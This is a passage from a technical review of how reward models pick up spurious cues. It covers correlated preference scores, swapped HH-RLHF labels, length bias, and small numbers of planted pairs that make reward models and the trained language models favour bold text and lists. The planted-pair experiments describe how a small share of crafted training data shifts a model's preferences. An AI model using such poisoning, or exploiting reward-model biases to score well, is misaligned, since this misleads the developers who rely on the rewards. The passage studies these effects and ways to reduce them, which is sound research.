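T = ρI + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is independent of I and also has a variance of 1. Plotted with I on one axis and Z on the other, the pairs scatter equally in all directions around the origin. The line I = 0 separates pairs in which one response leads on instruction-following from pairs in which the other does, and the line T = 0 does the same for truthfulness. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). Disagreeing pairs fill the two opposite wedges between them, so their share of the full circle is

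2 arccos(ρ)/2π = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

In a training set of 15,000 pairs, the shares of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.14 at the four correlations in the sweep amount to about 7,500, 6,050, 4,430 and 2,150 disagreeing pairs. These counts are approximate because whole-number scores often give a difference of exactly zero, and such pairs neither agree nor disagree.

### Overlap, and two explanations for the loss

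Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relate these counts to a condition from causal inference called overlap, or positivity. To estimate the effect of a medical treatment, a researcher needs both treated and untreated patients of every type. If every old patient received the drug and no young patient did, the researcher could not separate the effect of the drug from the effect of age. In preference learning, properties of the response, such as truthfulness, take the place of the treatment. These properties are not observed directly because the model receives only text, so the researchers call their version latent positivity. It requires every combination of the properties to have some chance of appearing in the data, including responses that are truthful but ignore the instructions.

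Overlap shrinks as the correlation rises, but even at 0.9 the two scores conflict in about one pair in seven. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the loss as statistical. The data still determine the right weights in principle, but a finite sample with few disagreeing pairs gives high-variance estimates. Overlap would fail only at a correlation of 1, which they approach in a separate debiasing experiment with different variables.

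Sampling error does not explain the shape of the decline well. In an ordinary linear regression with two inputs, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1 at zero correlation, 1.10 at 0.3, 1.56 at 0.6 and 5.26 at 0.9. If sampling error caused most of the loss, accuracy should have barely changed between 0 and 0.3 and fallen mainly between 0.6 and 0.9. Instead, it fell most between 0 and 0.3. The network is not a two-input regression, and three runs per setting leave some doubt about differences of half a point, but the results show no sign of a fivefold increase in variance at 0.9.

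Another possible cause is that the network reads both scores poorly. A matched accuracy below 70% means that it often misjudges quality even when training includes plenty of disagreeing pairs. Some arithmetic, which is not from the paper, shows what follows from this. The reward can be split into a part that depends on the sum of the two differences and a part that depends on the contrast between them:

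reward difference = (I + T)/2 + (I − T)/4

As the correlation rises, the sum varies more from pair to pair and the contrast varies less. If the network estimates I and T with errors of a fixed size, its estimate of the contrast is eventually almost entirely error, so the best prediction for the training distribution gives that estimate very little weight. The network then scores general quality and loses most of the three-to-one preference for instruction-following.

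The size of the effect depends on how large the errors are. If they are independent and have twice the variance of the score differences, accuracy on uncorrelated data is about 70%, close to the measured 69.3%. The best predictor then keeps a fraction (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ) of the sum and (1 − ρ)/(3 − ρ) of the contrast. At a correlation of 0.9, these fractions are 0.487 and 0.048. Instruction-following receives a weight of 0.487/2 + 0.048/4 = 0.255 and truthfulness 0.487/2 − 0.048/4 = 0.232, so the two count almost equally.

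| Training correlation | Best ratio of instruction-following to truthfulness | Calculated accuracy on disagreeing pairs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 to 1 | 65% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 to 1 | 63% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 61% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 59% | 57.8% |

The calculated column assumes unlimited training data and normally distributed scores, with test pairs drawn from the disagreeing pairs of an uncorrelated set. Although the calculation leaves out sampling error, its values are within about 1.5 points of every measurement. It also reproduces the gap at zero correlation, which supports the view that disagreeing pairs are simply harder. The calculation has no switch point, because instruction-following keeps the larger weight at every correlation below 1.

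However, the same calculation predicts that matched accuracy should rise to about 74% at a correlation of 0.9, because pairs in which both scores agree are easier and become more common. Instead, it fell to 67.6%, so something else must have made the matched pairs harder at high correlations. One possible cause is pairs with equal rewards, which have random labels, so no model can exceed 50% accuracy on them. If building a highly correlated set increased the share of such pairs, accuracy would fall for reasons unrelated to the weights. Pairs with smaller differences in quality would have a similar effect.

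A larger training set with the same correlation would restore the lost accuracy if sampling error caused the loss, whereas if imperfect reading caused it, more pairs would help only as far as they improved the network's estimates of each score. The rest of the loss would remain, as in Moya and colleagues' analysis of models that miss some core features. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used a single training size of 15,000 pairs. Repeating it with 150,000 pairs would test them directly, but the full dataset may be too small to supply that many at every correlation.

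### Wrong weights instead of a shortcut

Unlike a planted phrase, truthfulness is part of the reward by construction, so a debiasing method that removed it from the model's score would do damage, particularly in pairs where the responses follow the instructions equally well. The error here is giving truthfulness too much weight relative to instruction-following. A model that relied on a planted phrase could fall to zero accuracy on a reversed test set, but a model that scores general quality does no worse than guess when the two qualities conflict. By the calculation above, its accuracy stays at or above about 58% even as the correlation approaches 1.

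Accuracy alone also doesn't show which mistake the networks made. A network would lose accuracy on pairs where the two scores disagree if it overweighted truthfulness, but also if it estimated both scores badly. Testing reliance by changing one quality at a time would distinguish these mistakes.

### Correlations in ordinary data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the natural correlation between the two scores in UltraFeedback as 0.63. By the arcsine formula, the scores would disagree on 28% of pairs, or about 4,250 of 15,000. In the sweep, the network trained at a correlation of 0.6 had already lost 4.8 of the 6.7 points, so the dataset's natural correlation is strong enough to do harm. The figure doesn't seem peculiar to GPT-4's scoring. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, used a Qwen3 model to score responses on the same two qualities and gives a correlation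 of 0.641 after removing the effects of the prompt and of the model that wrote the response.

Direct counts of disagreement are lower than the formula suggests. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared helpfulness with each of the other three UltraFeedback scores and dropped ties. Helpfulness disagreed with instruction-following in 16.4% of pairs, with honesty in 18.1% and with truthfulness in 19.2%. They did not compare truthfulness with instruction-following, so these figures do not directly check the 28%. Dropping ties also removes many close calls, the pairs most likely to produce a disagreement. In HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, helpfulness and correctness disagreed in only 2.7% of pairs. A training set of 15,000 such pairs would contain about 400 disagreements, less than a fifth of the number at the hardest setting in the sweep.

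Some ways of choosing pairs remove even more of the disagreement between aspects. For Apertus 1.5, the developers collected responses to every prompt from 24 models and paired the response with the highest average score on four aspects with the one that had the lowest. In 93.4% of the resulting pairs, the averages differed by at least three points on the five-point scale. No single aspect can differ by more than four points, so none of the four can favour the rejected response in those pairs, and at most 6.6% of all pairs can contain any disagreement between aspects. A model trained on such data gets clear evidence about which responses are good overall, but little about which quality should take priority when two conflict.

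Researchers disagree about whether conflicting pairs are worth keeping. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) treats them as an obstacle to training one model on several objectives, and proposes new responses that beat both originals on every objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) treats them as useful supervision. Its method for choosing which pairs to label picked conflicting ones 29–44% of the time on UltraFeedback, although it doesn't target them. It picks them because a model can't satisfy every objective on such a pair and so makes large errors there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results favour keeping conflicting pairs when a reward model must infer the weights from people's choices. Replacing such a pair with a response that is better on every objective would remove the comparison that shows which quality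 people put first.

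## HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped

A reward model may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the labels well, or because the model has learned too little about quality. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs makes quality harder to learn without adding any feature to the responses. Swapping half of the pairs makes the labels random, so no property of the responses predicts them.

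Researchers reported an experiment of this kind in March 2026, together with a study in which people failed to notice 91% of secret swaps of their own choices. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs of conversations between people and an assistant. They swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. At each rate, they trained two models for one pass through the data. They used five random seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and three for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

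### Why accuracy and margin come apart

Accuracy depends only on which response in each test pair scores higher. The mean reward margin, the average of the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, also depends on the size of the differences. Randomly swapping labels affects the size of these differences much more than their sign.

Suppose that people prefer response A with probability p. After random swaps at rate ε, the label favours A with probability

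p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

At any swap rate below 50%, p′ stays on the same side of 1/2 as p, so an ideal learner would rank every pair as before, but with less confidence. If p is 0.95, the ideal margin is 2.94 on clean labels. Swapping 20% of the labels makes p′ 0.77 and lowers the margin to 1.21. When p is near 1/2, swapping multiplies the margin by about 1 − 2ε.

The table lists the accuracy drops measured with the DeBERTa models next to the margins this formula gives. The accuracy levels assume that a model trained on random labels scores 50%.

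| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy | Ideal margin kept, close pair | Ideal margin kept, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 66.5% | 80% | 62% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 64.9% | 60% | 41% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 62.9% | 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

A second calculation supports the estimate of 67.4%. The researchers divided the average change in margin by its standard deviation across pairs and got 0.447 at a swap rate of 50%. The margins were close to zero at that rate, so 0.447 is roughly the mean of the clean margins divided by their standard deviation. If the clean margins followed a normal distribution with this ratio, 67.3% of them would be positive.

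Real models do lose some accuracy, because each label carries less information. For close pairs, the information per label falls in proportion to (1 − 2ε)², so 160,800 pairs with 30% of their labels swapped carry about as much information as 25,700 clean ones, which is still a usable training set. The clean model was only about 17 points better than guessing, so the 4.5 points lost at a swap rate of 30% are a quarter of that advantage. The researchers therefore understate the loss at the upper end when they call accuracy "virtually unchanged" over the range in which the margin halves.

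Many individual rankings also change even when accuracy is stable. At a swap rate of 10%, the model reversed the clean model's ranking in 11.3% of pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. These figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of those reversals would occur between any two training runs. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% on clean labels to almost none at a swap rate of 50%, and confident mistakes did not become more common.

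Developers with a clean model for comparison could often detect the damage. When one clean model and one swapped model were tested on the same preference pairs, the difference was statistically significant in 64% of comparisons at a swap rate of 10%, and in all of them at 20% and above. An accuracy of 65% on HH-RLHF would look ordinary without a clean model to compare it with.

Swapping labels also made the reward models worse at selecting responses. The researchers tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. A separate reference score improved by 0.335 with the reward model trained on clean labels, but hardly at all with the one trained on random labels. The random-label model's own scores for the chosen responses still rose as more responses were sampled, because the highest of a set of arbitrary scores tends to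 increase as the set grows.

Moderate label noise also has a mild effect on datasets other than HH-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) proposed "noise invariance" as one of three measures for comparing preference datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B reward model scored 84.3% on the RewardBench test without added noise and 80.4% with 25% random labels. About half of random labels are still correct by chance, so 25% random labels correspond to a swap rate of about 12.5%. The noise reduced accuracy less on safety preferences than on reasoning or difficult chat prompts, perhaps because the core signal is clearer in safety preferences.

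### The swap rate that halves the margin

To summarise the decline in one number, the researchers fitted a curve to the mean margins:

m(ε) = m₀/(1 + e^(k(ε − ε₅₀)))

Here m₀ is the measured margin on clean labels, k sets the steepness, and ε₅₀ is the swap rate at which the margin falls to half of m₀. They estimated ε₅₀ at 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. They suggest that capacity affects robustness, so larger models may tolerate more corruption.

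Under the formula for p′, ideal margins shrink at least as fast as 1 − 2ε, so a learner of any size whose confidence always matched the label probabilities would lose half of its margin at or before a swap rate of 25%. Gemma's estimate is higher, at 32.6%. Unless the fitted curve is wrong, Gemma's confidence must have been too low on clean labels, too high on swapped ones, or both. The curve could be wrong, since the researchers trained no models between 30% and 50%, where the estimate falls. DeBERTa's estimate is below the ideal halfway point, which is about 23% because most ideal margins are modest at 67% accuracy. The twofold difference between the models may thus reflect how well training calibrated their scores, and two architectures are too few to establish a trend with size.

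The researchers estimated that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before any were swapped. Swapping a wrong label corrects it, so the total error rate is less than the sum of the original error rate and the swap rate. If 12.5% of the labels are already wrong, a swap rate of 16.3% produces a total error rate of 24.7%.

### Two coefficients for length

The researchers also correlated the reward with 13 surface features of the 17,104 test responses, including length in characters. They report a correlation between reward and length of 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels and 0.39 for the model trained on random labels. They conclude that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length.

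The 0.16 and 0.39 are not directly comparable, because the first is a Pearson coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman coefficient, which compares only rank order. Both appear to describe DeBERTa, since the supplementary results around them average over its five seeds. The Pearson coefficient was 0.16 with no labels swapped, 0.22 at swap rates of 10% and 20%, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%. By that measure, the models trained with half the labels swapped depended on length no more than those trained on clean data. The Spearman coefficient did rise, peaking at 50%, but it rose from 0.16 to 0.39 only if its value on clean data was also 0.16.

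The researchers attribute the low Pearson coefficient at 50% to scores shrinking towards zero. Shrinking alone cannot cause it, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves both coefficients unchanged. The relation between length and score must also have changed shape. For example, a few extreme scores could have weakened the linear fit while barely affecting the ranks.

A rank correlation of 0.39 is high compared with models trained on useful labels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 with length for three released reward models with 8 billion parameters. Its test responses came from a different benchmark, so the comparison is rough.

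The correlation between length and reward is also harder to interpret because it pools responses to different prompts. The training loss does not stop a model from giving higher scores to all responses on topics that call for long answers. Length and reward would then correlate across the dataset even if the model never gave the longer response in a pair the higher score. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would show whether length affects which response the model scores higher.

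### Reliance on length without a training correlation

Swapping between 10% and 30% of the labels weakens every predictor of the label. If the longer response wins 55% of clean pairs, it wins 52% after 30% of the labels are swapped, and a core cue that was right 75% of the time is right 60% of the time. The core cue is still the better predictor, so swapping does not move length past the switch point. An ideal learner would rank responses the same way, so its reliance on length would not change. The rise in the Pearson coefficient from 0.16 to 0.29 must therefore come from imperfect learning. With fewer effective pairs, a model may still learn a conspicuous feature like length but fail to learn subtler signs of quality. This fits the bias towards easily extracted features that Hermann and colleagues found in classifiers.

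*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) deliberately uses a similar asymmetry. It trains a small secondary model to capture length bias, and adds random noise to that model's input to obscure the text's meaning but not its length. The noise doesn't affect the labels, so the secondary model can still learn their correlation with length.

When half of the labels are swapped at random, they are equivalent to coin flips, and a reward model can learn almost nothing from them. In 160,800 such pairs, the share in which the longer response is labelled as preferred will usually lie between 49.75% and 50.25%. An imbalance that small could still affect the order of nearly equal scores, but it would favour long responses in some runs and short ones in others. A consistent preference for long responses must therefore come from the pretrained model or from the way training changes it.

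The reversal rate is further evidence that something other than the labels determines the order of the scores. With 50% of the labels swapped, the models reversed the clean models' ranking in 43.7% of pairs (±1.5 points). Two unrelated models, one of them at chance accuracy, should disagree on 50%. Length probably explains only part of the extra agreement. If the correlations with length of 0.16 and 0.39 applied to pairs and the models had nothing else in common, a normal approximation gives about 48% disagreement. The researchers reused the same seeds at every swap rate, so the models may also have shared the random starting values of the layer that turns the pretrained model's output into a score.

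Other experiments confirm that reward models retain tendencies from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used each model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. This gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and then levelled off without closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also inherit a preference for text written by their own base model, whichever preference dataset they were trained on.

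Informative labels can override a base model's existing tendencies. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), base models preferred different prefixes before preference training, but training made the resulting reward models very similar. When a random half of the labels are swapped, they contain no consistent preference that could override these tendencies.

None of this shows that pretrained models favour long responses in general. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed the association between length and preference from three datasets by discarding pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. They then measured the Pearson correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt.

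| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Length correlation, original data | Length correlation, balanced data | Reward model accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered with web search) | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 52.6% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 61.9% |
| RLCD (dialogue with automatic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 73.1% |

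Like the coin-flip models, the balanced WebGPT model had learned almost nothing about quality. Yet it slightly favoured shorter responses, which is evidence against a universal preference for length. On RLCD, a strong length correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing. Singhal and colleagues found that models' most confident predictions during training, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length, and concluded that a small set of easy examples may dominate what the model learns. Balancing also leaves in place any other feature that tends to make good RLCD responses longer, so the remaining correlation need not be inherited.

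### A control for planted correlations

In a correlation sweep, a model's reliance on a feature may come partly from tendencies it had before preference training, as well as from the correlation in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a much stronger correlation between a feature and a reward model's choices than between that feature and human labels as a sign of amplification, but an earlier tendency would produce the same gap. A pretrained model may also already associate a planted phrase such as "Sure, here is the response:" with helpful answers.

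The simplest control is a model trained with the feature at a strength of 0.5 and the labels intact. If this model still prefers the feature, that preference cannot come from the feature's correlation with the label. Coin-flip labels are a poor substitute because they also remove the core signal, and learning that signal may itself weaken an inherited preference.

Training a second model at the mirrored strength would separate the inherited effect from the learned effect at each step of a sweep. Suppose a phrase adds 2.5 points to a response's score after training at strength 0.9 and subtracts 1.9 points after training at strength 0.1. If the two effects simply add, the inherited effect is the average of the two score changes, 0.3 points, and the learned effect is half their difference, 2.2 points. For the coin-flip models, the equivalent is to invert every label and train again. The labels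 stay just as random, and inverting them reverses the effect of any chance patterns they contain but not an inherited preference for length.

An experimenter would also need scores from before the first step and at intervals afterwards to tell whether a length preference comes from pretraining or from the training process. Christian and colleagues collected scores every 1,000 steps. The layer that produces the score starts from random values, so a single untrained model could favour long or short responses by chance. Untrained models would have to share the same preference across many starting values to show that it comes from the pretrained model. If the preference instead appears during training on coin flips, with the same sign in the original and inverted runs, the training process is the source.

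## Format bias from a small share of planted pairs

A spurious correlation can have a strength of 1 and a prevalence near zero if the feature appears in very few pairs but always accompanies the preferred response in them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) produced such correlations for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed both formats from a preference dataset, added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response always won, and measured how strongly a reward model came to prefer the format. They then used some of these reward models to train language models.

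### Building the planted pairs

Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback and kept the 71,600 pairs whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than one point. They then deleted pairs containing bold text or lists, so neither format could predict the label in the remaining pairs, which served as the baseline dataset.

The planted pairs came from seven open language models' responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Each pair consisted of a response that contained the format and a copy with the format removed. The formatted version was labeled as preferred and the stripped version as rejected. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, only the format could explain the label. The same process supplied 200 test pairs for each format, and a model with no format preference should choose the formatted version in about half of them.

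The planted pairs made up 0.14%, 0.35%, 0.70% or 1.40% of the data. Out of 71,600 pairs, these shares are almost exactly 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, so those are probably the numbers used. The true shares may be higher, because deleting both formats in a later experiment removed 57% of the pairs. If the same happened here, about 31,000 pairs remained, and 500 planted pairs made up 1.6% of the training data.

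### Preference at each dose

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into a reward model with one pass through each mixture. They planted one format at a time, and the table gives the share of test pairs in which the model scored the formatted version higher.

| Planted share | Probable number of pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
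| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

The first 100 list pairs raised the preference for lists by 20.5 points, and the next 900 added only eight. The preference for bold text rose slowly up to 250 pairs and then jumped by 22 points. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about three points, so the small differences between successive numbers of list pairs could be due to chance. When the researchers planted 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs together, the preference was 83.0% for bold text and 80.0% for lists.

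The baseline model preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs (115 of 200), about two standard errors above 50%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias that survived the deletion. In their later debiasing experiment, a model trained after the same kind of deletion preferred bold text in 49.0% of pairs, so the evidence for a surviving bias is weak.

They did not report the reward models' ordinary accuracy at each dose. A standard benchmark would probably not have revealed the preference for bold text. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, at most 1.5% of the pairs in any category have bold text in only one response.

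The test pairs also never set format against quality, so a preference of 88% for bold text does not mean that the model would choose a poor answer in bold over a good plain one. *RM-Bench* (Liu et al.) tested that conflict more closely on nearly 40 released reward models. Even leading models averaged only 46.6% accuracy when style interfered with the judgment, which is worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4, as the judge, ranked response A below response B until A had bold text or a list, but two selected examples do not show how often this happens.

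### Why a few hundred pairs suffice

Only the planted training pairs contained the format, so only they could change its weight, and all of them increased it. With 71,600 other pairs and batches of 128, adding 500 planted pairs put about one in each batch. The ideal weight does not depend on the share of planted pairs, and at a strength of 1 it has no upper limit, so the number of planted pairs mattered only because training stopped after one pass.

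Matching the content of the two responses made each planted pair more effective at creating format bias. A model can reduce its loss on an ordinary pair by learning something about quality, but on these pairs it could do so only by learning about format. Bold text and lists are also easy to detect because fixed symbols mark them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text in about 43% of its responses and lists in about 57%, so the reward model needed to learn little to recognise them.

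Deleting the formats beforehand made the model unusually easy to influence. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of rejected ones contain lists. If lists appear independently in the two responses, 71,600 pairs include about 13,000 counterexamples, and the strength of the correlation is 0.577. Adding 500 pairs that favour lists would raise it only to 0.584. The experiment therefore does not show that 500 planted pairs would noticeably change a reward model trained on ordinary data.

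Ordinary data produced a stronger preference than any of the planted doses. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with no formats deleted or planted, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. If only strength mattered, the planted lists should have had more influence, because lists in ordinary data have a strength of 0.577, for which the ideal weight is only 0.31. The results fit better with Moya and colleagues' account of early training, in which a weight grows with the feature's average excess in preferred responses. For lists, that excess is 6.6 percentage points in ordinary UltraFeedback but at most 1.4 in the planted sets. For bold text, it is 0.5 points in ordinary data and 0.7 at the highest single dose, and the resulting preferences were almost equal, at 89.0% and 88.0%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary figures come from a different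 selection of UltraFeedback pairs, but it suggests that a common, unreliable cue can have more influence after one pass than a rare cue that is perfectly reliable.

### From the reward model to generated text

Zhang and colleagues first tested the effect on generated text with best-of-n selection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the responses, and they were scored by the reward model whose training data had planted pairs for both formats. As the number of responses to choose from grew to 256, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the baseline reward model, though typically by less, so the planted pairs explain only part of the increase. Even a reward model with no format bias would choose more responses with lists if Llama's better responses tended to contain them.

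DPO training gave a similar result. The language model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed a preference pair. After training on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used both formats more often with all four reward models, including the baseline.

The researchers then compared offline and online training, starting from a version of Llama that rarely used bold text. Offline DPO trained on the starting model's responses to all 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the latest model wrote new responses in each. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also trains on the model's newest responses. All three methods used the reward model trained on data with both formats planted.

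| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

New responses matter so much for bold text because the starting model rarely uses it. If 0.37% of its responses contain bold text, the chance that at least one of five does is about 1.8%, so a preference for bold text can affect very few of the offline pairs. After one round the model uses bold text more often, so the reward model can favour it in more of the next round's pairs. Lists were already common, so offline DPO increased them substantially without this feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of 20,000 prompts produced about as much format bias as offline training on all 60,000, which suggests that refreshing the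 responses mattered more than adding prompts.

However, they did not run iterative DPO or PPO with the baseline reward model, so the table does not show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. Other researchers had earlier trained a model by iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model trained on a larger preference dataset without these planted pairs. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses. The win rates are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and a version of GPT-4 preferred the bold version in 89.5% of the test pairs. The benchmark adjusts for length but not for bold text or lists.

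### Filtering and a separate output for format

In the debiasing experiment, deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed the format preference, but also 57% of the data. The average score over RewardBench's four categories fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough, mainly because of this drop. They did not compare filtering with deleting 57% of the pairs at random, so the cause could be either the smaller dataset or the loss of the kinds of prompts that people usually answer with lists.

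Their alternative, adapted from a method for length bias, gives the reward model two outputs: r_A for quality and r_D for format. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels. An additional loss, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, controls how each output relates to k, the number of bold words or list items in a response:

format loss = |corr(r_A, k)| − corr(r_D, k)

Minimising this loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and the format towards zero and makes the format score follow k as closely as possible. Developers can then discard r_D and rank responses by r_A. (The paper names r_D as the score used for evaluation, but this must be a slip, since r_D is the output that tracks format.)

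A rare format such as bold text may be missing from a batch, which leaves the correlation undefined. The researchers therefore grouped pairs that contained the format and skipped the format loss for batches without it. For bold text with a loss weight of 0.1, this raised accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat category from 84.2% to 98.0%. For lists, which are far more common, accuracy was 98.4% with or without this change.

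With this grouping and both formats controlled, the model preferred bold text in 50.5% of test pairs and lists in 53.0%. Its average RewardBench score was 85.7%, slightly above the ordinary model's. The benchmark scores exclude pairs in which only one response had either format, so they do not measure whether the model still recognises when a list is useful.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary UltraFeedback data, not on the planted mixtures, so they did not measure its debiasing gain at a strength of 1. It should work well on their planted pairs, because r_D can explain those labels without r_A. It would work less well if the format always accompanied better content, because keeping r_A uncorrelated with the format would then also remove information about quality. The method also requires developers to know which format to count.

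### Format strengths in natural data

Zhang and colleagues counted formats in four existing datasets. They report how often each format appears in preferred responses and in rejected responses, but not how many pairs have it in only one response. So the strengths below assume that the format appears independently in the two responses. If some prompts tend to produce lists in both responses, the true strengths are further from 0.5.

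| Dataset and judge | Bold, preferred / rejected | Implied strength | Lists, preferred / rejected | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 7.6% / 4.5% | 0.63 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 0.58 |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | 42.8% / 16.8% | 0.79 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 0.62 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 3.2% / 2.6% | 0.55 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 0.58 |
| RLHFlow (mixed sources) | 2.4% / 1.7% | 0.58 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 0.59 |

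These correlations do not show that the judges chose responses because of their format. AlpacaEval compares responses from 258 models with those of GPT-4, and the better models may use more bold text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback has weaker format correlations because GPT-4 scored specific qualities such as truthfulness instead of giving a general preference.

Even weak correlations can predict a trained model's preferences. The researchers tested FsfairX, a released reward model trained on the RLHFlow data, with pairs that differed only in format.

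| Format | Implied strength in the training data | FsfairX's preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.59 | 68.5% |
| Bold text | 0.58 | 95.5% |
| Links | 0.53 | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 0.52 | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 0.49 | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.45 | 15.0% |

The model favours the four formats with strengths above 0.5 and disfavours the two below it. Its preferences are much more extreme than the strengths, as expected when the two responses differ only in format. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, does not fit this pattern. It preferred exclamation marks in 72% of test pairs, although they were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses. It preferred bold text in only 37.5% of test pairs, although bold text was slightly more common in the preferred responses. Format preferences persist in newer reward models. *Automatically Finding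 Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing.

### People and reward models on the same rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a strong reward model with people on pairs in which GPT-4o had amplified one of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, with the majority setting the label. The average correlation between the features and the labels was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. If exactly one response has a feature and the order is random, the correlation is 2 × share − 1, where share is how often the judge chooses that response. By this formula, people chose the amplified response about 44% of the time and the reward model about 68%. These shares are approximate because the researchers measured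 length in tokens.

They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. That comparison ignores whether those preferences were for or against the features. On average, people slightly disliked the amplified features and the model favored them, so the model was not simply exaggerating these people's preferences.

A reward model may have learned its preferences from the choices of people other than the judges. Jargon had a strength of about 0.54 in the sampled training data, but the judges of the rewritten pairs chose the response with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. Four reward models trained on this data chose it 47.5% of the time on average, closer to the training data than to the judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that rewriting made the features more noticeable to people. Rewriting may also have changed other aspects of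 the responses, and the models may have acquired some preferences during pretraining. The researchers did not vary the strength in the training data, so the two correlations cannot separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues' dose experiment isolates the effect of the training data, but only for two formats.

To reduce the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, adding 250 ordinary pairs for two of the features. The models' preference for jargon fell by 25.8 points, for vagueness by 29.8 and for length by 15.2, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement with the human majority, averaged over the five features, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The smaller reductions for structure and flattery could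 be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals include zero.

These pairs are weaker evidence about the feature than pairs with identical content, because the preferred response was already better before the rewriting and a model can predict the label partly from quality. The pairs also create a new correlation between the feature and rejection. Since the feature now almost always appears in the rejected response, a model can learn to avoid it even where people find it useful.

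## Planted patterns in 10% or 90% of the data under three training methods

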